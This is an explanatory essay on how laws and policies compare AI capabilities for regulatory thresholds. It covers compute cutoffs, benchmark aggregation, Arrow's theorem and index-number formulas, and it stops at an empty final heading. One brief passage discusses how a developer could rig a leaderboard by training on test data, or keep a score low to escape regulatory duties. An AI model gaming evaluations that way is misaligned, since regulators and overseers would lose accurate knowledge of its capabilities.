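# Comparing the capability of different AI systems for regulatory thresholds

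## What a rule asks when it compares AI systems

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a company's own policy begins to impose duties on the developer of an AI system, ranging from filing a report to holding back a release. Since 2023, campaigners, legislators and regulators in Europe and the United States have proposed or adopted many such thresholds. Several are comparative, applying to systems more powerful than a named one or as capable as the most advanced. Capability here means what a system can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw out its abilities, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. An AI system has many abilities, which do not all improve together, and each year developers need less computing power to reach any given level of them. A phrase like "more capable" therefore needs a much more detailed definition before anyone can apply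 it.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known early wording comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest language model, eight days earlier. The letter had no legal force, but it is a useful example because it leaves nearly everything about the comparison undefined. "More powerful" could mean scoring higher on exams, being more useful to a programmer, or being more useful to someone planning an attack. The phrase also referred to systems that did not exist yet, so anyone applying it would have had to predict how a system would compare with GPT-4 before starting to train it.

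Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. It said that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some amount. Elsewhere on the same page, it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", but a model's size usually refers to its number of parameters, not the computation used to train it. OpenAI had published neither figure for GPT-4.

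### What goes into a model, and what comes out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out arbitrary, so the output is gibberish. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, because it has learned to continue text rather than carry out requests. The developer then trains it further, partly by fine-tuning it on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Increasingly, developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

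All of this is arithmetic, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. It measures a total and not a speed: a law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running for a week, it executes about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 10^25 operations, the figure in European law, would occupy about 1,000 such chips for a year, and 10^26, the figure in American state laws, about 10,000. (Chips in real training runs fall short of their rated speed, so developers need more of them or more time.)

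Counting training compute takes some judgment, because someone has to decide which training to include. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the choice now matters more.

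A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely used example, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark score measures how well a trained model performs, but only on the tasks the benchmark's designers thought to include. A regulator also has to wait until after training to get the score, whereas compute is an input that the developer can work out before training begins.

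Testers usually score a system rather than a model alone. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, its instructions and the amount of computing it may use while it runs. The same model may write mediocre code when it has to answer in one attempt and good code when it can run the code, read the error messages and try again. Most of the legal texts below attach duties to models, although people only use systems.

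### The legal wordings

The EU AI Act makes the most explicit comparison now in force. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

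That definition leaves several decisions open. "The most advanced" models could mean the single best one, in which case hardly any others would qualify and each new leader would push its predecessor out of the class, or it could mean the best twenty, which would make the class much larger. It is also unclear whether a model qualifies if it matches the leaders at mathematics but trails them at everything else. "Recorded" suggests test results, but the definition doesn't specify a test, a tester or a date. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide whether a given model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission's research centre has published an outside proposal, in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, for deriving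 a measure of capability from a varied set of benchmarks.

In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. These classification rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that they would become enforceable in August 2026, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Tens of models can all match "the most advanced" only if that phrase is read broadly. On any narrower reading, the presumption and the definition of high-impact capabilities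 now cover different sets of models.

California's legislators tried to write the comparison into the threshold. The first draft of Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks that developers commonly use for state-of-the-art models. A further clause covered a model that fell short on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". The drafters evidently foresaw that a developer might reach the same performance with less compute, and that a model might be weak on one test but strong on all the others. They did not specify which benchmarks counted, how close was "similar", or how to judge general capability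 when the benchmarks disagreed.

The words "in 2024" in the bill can be read as limiting the compute test to models trained that year, or as fixing the standard at the performance that 10^26 operations achieved in 2024. On the second reading, the standard stays the same as methods improve. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2024) reports in a footnote that the words had survived earlier redrafting by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to delete them. Without them, the benchmark clause doesn't specify a year. Since 10^26 operations produce more capability each year, "similar performance" to a model trained with that much compute becomes harder to achieve, and a model that met the standard in 2024 might not meet it in 2027. The legislature passed a later version of the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

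California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, does not compare the performance of AI systems. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that was trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

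New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition almost word for word, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The version the legislature first passed in 2025 covered a model trained on more than 10^26 operations only if its compute also cost over $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Under a condition like that, more models above 10^26 fall outside the law as chips get cheaper. The governor signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier law.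 Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared.

A bare operation count is attractive because a developer can tell whether the law applies, but it leaves the word "frontier" undefined. Models above 10^26 operations are not necessarily the leading ones, and California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition.

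The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used a comparison to exempt some models from export controls. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, starting at 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So were closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", even above 10^26, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption makes sense, since there is little point in restricting a model worse than one anyone can already download. But the line would have moved with every new open release, and "less powerful" raises the same difficulty as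 the 2023 letter. For models built on top of an open-weight one, the National Law Review describes a more exact test: the control applied if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Even this test requires someone to decide which open-weight model is the most advanced. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule, so no exporter had to make that decision.

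### Three questions in one phrase

Behind these wordings are at least three questions, and a system can get a different answer to each.

On their natural reading, the open letter and the export exemption both depend on whether one system is better overall than another. Deciding that means ranking the two systems across everything they can do, which requires some way of weighing one ability against another. The answer determines whether a rule tied to an existing system applies to a new one, and so whether a laboratory may begin a training run or an exporter may skip the licence. A developer whose model leads on some tests and trails on others can argue either way, and will presumably argue for whichever answer costs it less.

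Whether one AI system is more dangerous than another depends on a few abilities and what they would let somebody do. The first draft of SB 1047 called these hazardous capabilities. Its examples included enabling a mass-casualty weapon, or cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, where the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The comparison helps decide which safeguards a model needs, including how tightly to secure its weights, what to restrict, and whether to release it at all. Overall quality is a poor guide to these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ mentions researchers who showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. Such a model would score below GPT-4 on almost any general benchmark.

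Whether a system belongs to the current frontier depends on how it compares with other systems of its time. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the frontier as "the largest and most advanced models available at any given time", and thought the risks of theft and diversion might be most acute there. Another argument for watching the frontier is that nobody has yet seen what the newest models can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, where scores stayed near zero in the smaller versions and then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though it acknowledges that some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Frontier membership determines who must report, test and publish. Those duties are fairly light, so a rough measure may be good enough. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as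 a first filter of this sort, and deciding the safeguards through closer evaluation.

The answers also change differently over time. When competitors overtake a model, it is no longer at the frontier, but it can still do whatever it could do for an attacker before. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

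SB 53 separates the questions more clearly than the other texts do. It uses compute to determine which models are in scope, then requires large developers to set and apply their own thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The European rules combine the questions. They define high-impact capabilities relative to the frontier, but use that definition to classify models by risk. Technology's Legal Edge advises that a provider rebutting the presumption must show that its model poses no systemic risk, and that mitigation measures alone are not enough. A provider may therefore have to show this even if it wants to argue only that its model has fallen behind the frontier.

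The first draft of SB 1047 allowed the opposite inference, from general scores to safety. A developer could certify a planned model as safe if it would perform worse, on every relevant benchmark, than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or one already certified. This test was much stricter than the "similar general capability" test that brought a model under the bill. But the relevant benchmarks were those commonly used for state-of-the-art models, so a dangerous chemistry model with poor general knowledge and weak programming ability could score below a harmless chatbot on all of them.

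## When one system is better at everything, and when it is not

If one AI system scores at least as high as another on every test, and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and no sensible way of combining the scores could rank it lower. The test for certifying a model as safe in the first draft of SB 1047 came close to this kind of comparison. But in many pairs, each system is better at something. Suppose model X scores 40 in coding and 60 in biology, while model Y scores 80 in coding and 40 in biology. Neither dominates, so anyone who calls one of them more capable must also decide how much each score counts.

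Mathematicians call dominance a partial order. Its rankings are consistent, so if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. But it leaves some pairs, such as X and Y, unranked. Training compute gives a complete order, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

### How often one system dominates another

Suppose two systems take k tests with no ties. If each system is equally likely to win each test and the results are independent, the chance that the first system wins all k is (1/2)^k. The second has the same chance, so the chance that one of them dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k). That is one half for two tests, a quarter for three and 1 in 512 for ten.

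This matters for a law that covers models "more capable than" some reference model. With ten independent tests, a new model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating the reference model on all ten, and the same chance of doing worse on all ten. A law that covers only models that beat the reference on every test would therefore cover almost none, while a law that exempts only models that do worse on every test would cover almost all.

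A system that does well on one test tends to do well on others, which makes dominance more common than it would be if scores were independent. If scores on two tests follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that one system dominates the other is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or about 80% when ρ is 0.8.

Economists have studied the same problem in the Human Development Index (HDI), the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and standard of living. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) compared 177 countries and found that one dominated the other in 69.7% of pairs. If the three dimensions were independent, the figure would have been 25%. But among the top ten countries, one dominated the other in only 4 of 45 pairs. Leading AI models are probably similar. Dominance will usually separate a new model from one several years old,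 but it will often fail to separate two models at the frontier, where the regulator most needs an answer.

### Points, errors and odds

Someone has to choose a scale for the scores before deciding how much weight each test deserves. Suppose one system improves from 90% to 95% on a test, and another improves from 50% to 60%. The second improvement is twice as large in percentage points, but the first system has halved its errors, from 10 per 100 questions to 5, while the second has cut them by a fifth, from 50 to 40. The first improvement is also larger in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), at 0.75 against 0.41. The appropriate scale depends on how the system will be used. Someone who can check every answer may care about how many are right, whereas someone who leaves the system to work unsupervised will care more about how often it fails.

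The scale on which scores are averaged can decide which system ranks higher, even if every test has equal weight. A system that scores 90% and 60% on two tests averages 75%, while one that scores 95% and 50% averages 72.5%. If we average the log-odds of the scores instead, the second system ranks higher, with 1.47 against 1.30.

Rescaling can similarly reverse the ranking of X and Y. On the raw scores, Y leads by an average of 60 to 50. But suppose that existing systems' scores range from 35 to 65 in biology and from 0 to 100 in coding. If an analyst rescales each test so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 100, X's biology score becomes 83 and Y's becomes 17, and X leads by an average of 62 to 48. Dominance avoids this problem because, as Foster and colleagues point out, it is unaffected by any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores on each dimension.

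### Tests as voters

One way to avoid choosing a scale is to use only the rankings, treating each test as a vote. X and Y get one vote each, so they tie. With three or more systems, majority voting can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example from HELM, a public suite of language-model evaluations. They ranked three models on MMLU's formal logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they were searching for combinations of measures that would produce them. Speed and brevity are also not capabilities in the sense that matters here.

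In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem applies to rules that combine several rankings of three or more alternatives into one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for tests. In plain terms, the conditions are:

1. The rule accepts any combination of rankings that the tests could produce, and always returns an overall ranking without cycles.
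2. If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
3. No single test dictates the overall ranking regardless of the others.
4. The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test ranks A against B, and not on where any other system comes.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. Many leaderboards instead use win rates, which measure how often a system beats a rival across all the tests. Win rates fail the fourth condition.

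Zhang and Hardt construct a case with nine tests and three models, in which the first two models tie on 10 wins each and the third has 7. They then add a fourth model without changing how any test ranks the original three, and the second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16. (The paper misprints the first model's total as 17, which doesn't affect the order.) Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect with real models. When they added Llama-2 to a table of 15 models for one MMLU subject, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, and they found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects. If a legal threshold depended on win rates, one company's duties could change because another company had released a mediocre model.

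### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's voters supply only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If a point were worth the same on every test, a simple average would meet all four conditions, restated for scores instead of rankings. Adding a third system would not affect how X and Y compare, since that would depend only on their own scores.

But numbers alone are not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports the economist Amartya Sen's proof that the impossibility remains unless one voter's units are comparable with another's. For tests, this means that someone has to say how many points in biology make up for a lost point in coding. Percentages don't provide a common unit, because, as Zhang and Hardt note, points are easier to gain on some tests than on others, so an average rewards progress on the easy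 ones more. The exchange rate has to come from outside the tests, for example from what people will pay for each ability or how much harm it could do.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to have experts grade each ability as, say, novice, professional or world-leading, and take the median as the system's overall grade. This needs no numerical scale, but the coding experts and the biology experts must mean the same thing by "professional". If their standards differ too much, a result closely related to Arrow's applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

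Majority voting over an odd number of measures also produces no cycles if the models happen to fit along a line where each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its own point on the line. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures in HELM's MMLU data and found that this pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of them. The pattern is fairly common, but hardly common enough for a legislature to rely on.

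### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable the benchmarks of the time were, looking at seven that averaged scores and eleven that used win rates. For each benchmark, they calculated diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differed between its tests. They then searched for irrelevant changes that would disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. They added weaker models to the benchmarks that used win rates, and replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones in those that averaged scores.

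Benchmarks with more diverse tests produced less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and reordering was 0.96 when models were ranked by average score and 0.61 when they were ranked by win rate. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, whose tests ranged from common sense to mathematics, the search could move one model by 86% of the length of a 100-model table. On SuperGLUE, whose tests mostly agreed, the largest move was 33% of the table's length.

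These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a test's answers. It is also debatable whether such a change is "irrelevant", because random answers shrink the gaps between models on that test, which affects the average exactly as giving the test less weight would. So for averages, the finding is that the more the tests disagree, the more the ranking depends on their weights. The 2024 models and benchmarks are obsolete, but this will still be true of any new set of tests.

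Later work adds a complication. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a test lifts the model to first place on it. On a 24-task benchmark with 4,507 models, the median model needed 22 tasks under win rates but only 13 under averages. The rule that is most exposed to added models was therefore the hardest to rig. (Under a legal threshold a developer may want the opposite, a score low enough to escape the duties.)

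### Averages and cutoffs

An average lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another. Y's 40-point lead in coding more than makes up for its 20-point deficit in biology. If duties began at an average of 55, they would apply to Y and not to X, even though X is better at biology and might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

The United Nations had a similar worry about the Human Development Index (HDI), where high income could make up for short lives. In 2010 it replaced the ordinary average with the geometric mean, in which a low value on one dimension pulls the total down further. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe at 51 cents of annual income per person, so a policy that raised incomes by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would count as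 progress. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000. The change had lowered the value of longevity for most countries, and Ravallion suspected that the index's designers had not adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

For X and Y, the geometric means are 49 and 57, so Y still leads. But an extra biology point now raises Y's score as much as two coding points would, and raises X's only as much as two-thirds of a coding point. The more lopsided a system is towards biology, the less its score rises when it improves at biology. A specialist model with 95 in biology and 5 in coding has an ordinary average of 50 and a geometric mean of 22. This may make sense for judging how well-rounded a system is, but it is the opposite of what a regulator worried about weapons needs.

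A rule can instead set a separate cutoff for each ability, with a duty that begins when a system passes any one of them. If the cutoffs are 70 in coding and 50 in biology, Y passes the first and X passes the second, so the rule covers both. The duties can also differ, with tighter security against cyberattack for Y and restrictions on biological questions for X. Nobody has to weigh coding against biology, and other companies' models don't affect the result. The capability thresholds that developers set under SB 53 can work this way.

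Cutoffs have drawbacks too. They can show that both X and Y need attention, but not which is more capable, and someone has to justify each cutoff. Adding cutoffs also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless system has a 5% chance of passing each of ten cutoffs through measurement error, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one. Cutoffs can also miss dangerous combinations of skills. A system with 69 in coding and 49 in biology falls below both cutoffs, although it might be more help than X with an attack that needs both skills.

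### Rankings that hold for a range of weights

People who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on the ranking. If coding gets a share w of the total weight and biology gets the rest, Y leads X by 40w − 20(1 − w), or 60w − 20, so Y ranks higher whenever coding gets more than a third of the weight. Officials who argue over whether coding deserves 40% or 70% can still agree that Y is ahead. A group concerned mainly with biological weapons might argue over coding weights between 0 and 30%, and could still agree that X is ahead. If the disputed range runs from 20% to 50%, the ranking depends on the weight chosen.

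Foster and colleagues developed this approach for the HDI. They proved that a ranking holds for every possible weighting only if one alternative dominates the other, since some weightings put all the weight on a single dimension. For other pairs, they measure robustness as r = A/(A + B), where A is the leader's advantage at the initial weights and B is the largest advantage the other alternative could have under any weights. With equal initial weights, Y leads X by 10 points, and X could lead by as much as 20 if only biology counted, so r is 10/30, or one third. Y therefore stays ahead or level if we replace up to a third of the initial weighting with any other weighting.

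Two leads of the same size can differ in how well they hold up when the weights change. In the HDI data, Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada, both by 0.006. Australia dominated Sweden, so its lead held under any weights, but Ireland's lead had a robustness of only 14%. The United States' lead over Switzerland had a robustness of 1.9%.

*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) gives a version that is probably easier for a regulator to use. It starts from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each dimension. A legislature can debate whether biology should count for at least 30% of the total, but few legislators will have a view on the right value of r.

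*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) argues that anyone who publishes a combined index should state its trade-offs and test how far its rankings depend on the weights. Ravallion coined the term "mashup index" for an index whose producer is largely free to choose the components and weights because theory offers little guidance. Many combined scores for AI systems fit that description. He is more sympathetic to a "dashboard" that reports each component separately. For X and Y, that would mean publishing the four original scores. This loses no information, but it doesn't determine whether a duty applies unless the law also sets cutoffs.

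Using a range of weights still requires choosing a scale. Y leads on the raw scores if coding gets more than one third of the weight, but on the stretched scores, where X had 83 in biology and Y had 17, coding must get more than five-eighths. If a law gave coding between 40% and 60% of the weight, Y would lead on the raw scores and X on the stretched ones.

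## Index numbers: how weights and reference dates decide the answer

Economists who measure output or living standards also have to combine unlike things, and they usually weight them by price. They can't add tonnes of rice to haircuts, so they add up what each costs. The result is an index number, a single figure that summarises the change or difference in many quantities by weighting them. Because prices change, economists have to choose which date's prices to use, and that choice can reverse the answer.

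Governments have used index numbers for centuries. *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2025) traces one method to the Massachusetts legislature, which adjusted soldiers' pay during the American Revolution in line with the cost of a fixed basket of goods. The standard reference today is the *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), which the IMF produces with five other international bodies. Most of this work concerns prices, but every price index has a matching quantity index. Comparing AI systems requires a quantity index, with test scores as the quantities and the value of a point on each test as its price.

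### Old weights and new weights

Suppose that model X scores 40 in coding and 60 in biology, and that model Y, released later, scores 80 in coding and 40 in biology. When X came out, a biology point was worth three coding points, so the weights on coding and biology were 1 and 3. By the time Y came out, a coding point was worth two biology points, so the weights were 2 and 1.

Write q₀ and q₁ for the scores of the old and new models, p₀ and p₁ for the weights at the two dates, and Σ for a sum over all the tests. The classic formulas are:

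- Laspeyres, with the old weights: Q_L = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀
- Paasche, with the new weights: Q_P = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀
- Fisher, the geometric mean of the two: Q_F = √(Q_L × Q_P)

| Formula | Total for X | Total for Y | Y relative to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres, weights (1, 3) | 220 | 200 | 0.91 |
| Paasche, weights (2, 1) | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |
| Fisher | – | – | 1.14 |

Y is 9% less capable than X with the old weights, 43% more capable with the new ones, and 14% more capable by Fisher's formula. A law covering systems "more capable than X" would exempt Y in the first case and cover it in the other two, although neither model's scores have changed.

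Diewert and Shimizu regard the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas as equally plausible, so they recommend an even-handed average of the two. The way of averaging matters much less than the weights. Another respected formula, the Törnqvist index, averages the logarithms of the score ratios, weighting each test by its average share of the total value at the two dates. For X and Y it also gives 14%, while moving from the old weights to the new ones changes the result by 52 percentage points.

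Percentages like these also depend on treating a score of zero as no ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25%. If both tests worked this way and an analyst subtracted 25 points from every score, Y's deficit at the old weights would grow from 9% to 17%, and its lead on Fisher's formula from 14% to 27%. A phrase like "20% more capable" therefore means little unless the law also defines which score counts as zero ability.

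### What takes the place of prices

Test scores have no market prices to use as weights, because points on a test aren't bought and sold. A regulator would have to get the weights from somewhere else, and the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Weights based on market value suit a comparison of overall quality. The weight on coding would be the amount buyers will pay for one more point on a coding measure, which hedonic methods try to estimate from the prices of products with different characteristics. But buyers pay for what benefits them, and most would pay nothing extra for a model that is less useful to a terrorist.

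Frequency of use is easier to measure because developers can count requests by subject. But it gives almost no weight to rare requests, no matter how harmful, and counts a request for a limerick as much as one for a legal contract.

Risk weights would reflect the expected harm from one more point of each ability. They fit a comparison of danger best, but nobody can observe them directly, so a regulator would have to rely on experts who disagree. They can also move in the opposite direction from market weights. For example, a new vaccine could lower the risk weight on biology while demand from drug companies raised its market weight.

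Most existing combined scores for AI don't address the question. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. These weights are editorial judgments that may be sensible for someone choosing a model to buy, but they don't measure what an extra point is worth to anyone or how much harm it could do.

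### Tests for a good formula

The American economist Irving Fisher listed 126 index formulas in *The Making of Index Numbers* (1922), as *Reliability of Ideal Indexes* (2022) notes. He proposed choosing between them by checking each one's properties, and argued that the formula now named after him was ideal for every purpose. Cruz e Silva and Almeida (2020), in *The making of index numbers in the early 1920s*, found only one other leading authority who supported him in the debate. Economists have judged formulas by their properties ever since, using a growing list of tests.

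The identity test requires the index to equal 1 when two models have the same scores, even if the weights have changed. All of the formulas above pass this test.

The time reversal test requires the comparison of Y with X to be the inverse of the comparison of X with Y. The Laspeyres formula fails this test. It uses the weights of whichever model is the base, so it puts Y at 0.91 of X when X is the base, and X at 0.70 of Y when Y is the base. Each model comes out less capable than the other, and both developers could use the formula to claim an exemption. Under the Paasche formula, each model comes out more capable than the other. According to Diewert and Shimizu, the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson was so upset to find common formulas failing this test that in 1896 he proposed giving up index numbers. Fisher's formula passes, putting Y at 1.14 times X and X at 0.88 times Y.

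Fisher's formula is the only one that passes all 21 tests listed by Diewert and Shimizu. But four of the tests are enough to single it out, and Diewert and Shimizu call two of those four controversial, so the result supports the formula less strongly than it seems to.

Fisher's formula fails a further test called transitivity, or circularity, which requires that comparing Y with X through a third model give the same answer as comparing them directly. Suppose model W was released on the same date as X and specialises in coding, with 90 in coding and 10 in biology. Fisher's formula puts W at 0.55 times X, and Y at 1.32 times W. Multiplying the two puts Y at 0.72 times X, so Y is 28% less capable than X when compared through W and 14% more capable when compared directly.

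Transitivity has a high price. In 1926 Alexander Konüs and Sergei Byushgens proved that if a formula is transitive, always positive, passes the identity test and ignores changes in units of measurement, it must be a weighted geometric mean with constant weights:

Q = (coding ratio)^a × (biology ratio)^b, where a and b never change.

Diewert and Shimizu point out that an ordinary weighted sum is also transitive, and handles changes of units properly if the weights are converted along with the scores. Either way, transitivity requires constant weights. Fisher knew this and preferred to give up transitivity. He thought that comparing 1913 with 1914 called for different weights than comparing 1913 with 1915.

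The economist Matthijs van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, asked for much less and still found it impossible. His theorem concerns countries' consumption, and he notes that it also applies to comparisons across years. For three or more AI models and two or more tests, his conditions are roughly:

1. A small enough change in scores or weights never reverses a clear ranking.
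2. The weights that belong to each model's date affect the ranking.
3. A model that scores higher on every test ranks higher.
4. The ranking of two models depends only on their own scores and weights.

In outline, the proof starts from the fourth condition, which together with the others means that each model must have a total that depends only on its scores and the weights at its date. Suppose two models from different dates have identical scores, but the difference in weights makes the newer one rank lower. If the newer model were then improved on every test, by too little to reverse the ranking, it would be better on every test and still rank lower, which breaks the third condition. The weights at each model's date therefore can't matter, which breaks the second condition.

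One fixed set of weights for all models satisfies the other three conditions. Van Veelen defends the second condition because an index without it could count a car and a tyre equally, but a legislature can avoid that by choosing sensible weights at the start. For a legal threshold, the second condition is probably the right one to give up, because developers need to know the weights before they train a model.

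### When the starting level does not matter

The tests check a formula's arithmetic properties. In 1924 Konüs started instead from what a cost-of-living index should measure, which he took to be the change in the cost of keeping a household equally well off. If C(u, p) is the least a household must spend to reach a standard of living u at prices p, the true index for a change in prices from p₀ to p₁ is C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀).

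The result usually depends on u. Suppose the price of food doubles and other prices stay the same. A poor household that spends 80% of its budget on food needs 80% more money to buy what it bought before, and a rich one that spends 20% on food needs only 20% more. (Both can get by on slightly less if they switch to other goods.) No single figure describes the change in the cost of living for both households.

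The exception is when preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people facing the same prices buy things in the same proportions. The cost of living then splits into two factors:

C(u, p) = u × c(p)

The u cancels, leaving the ratio c(p₁) / c(p₀), which is the same for everyone. The matching quantity index is f(q₁) / f(q₀), where f measures how well off someone is and doubles whenever every quantity doubles. *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality* (Samuelson and Swamy, 1974) bases its theory of index numbers on this condition.

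For AI systems, homotheticity would mean that the trade-off between coding and biology depends only on the ratio of the two scores. Someone who would give up two biology points for one coding point in a model scoring 20 in coding and 30 in biology would make the same trade in a model scoring 40 and 60. This seems unlikely, because better coding may be almost worthless while most of a model's programs fail to run, and very valuable once the model can finish a project without help. If so, how much better Y is than X depends on whether the user wants a chatbot or an autonomous programmer.

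*Exact and superlative index numbers* (Diewert, 1976) gives the best theoretical argument for Fisher's formula. Suppose that usefulness is f(q) = √(ΣΣ aᵢⱼqᵢqⱼ), a form that can closely approximate any homothetic preferences around a given point. If people choose the best quantities they can afford, Fisher's quantity index equals f(q₁) / f(q₀) exactly, with no need to estimate the coefficients aᵢⱼ. Diewert called formulas with this property superlative. A draft chapter of the IMF manual shows that the main superlative formulas closely approximate one another when prices and quantities change little.

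This argument doesn't support the 14% figure for X and Y. Suppose the weights are prices, and a buyer chose X at the old date and Y at the new one. At the old prices X cost 220 and Y cost 200, so the buyer preferred X even though Y was cheaper. At the new prices X cost 140 and Y still cost 200, yet the buyer chose Y. Nobody with stable preferences makes both choices, so the buyer's preferences must have changed, and there is no single scale of usefulness on which to measure the 14%. The figure is a compromise between the values of two dates. The same will often be true of the weights used to compare AI systems, which change when people find new uses or new threats.

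### Chaining when tests are retired

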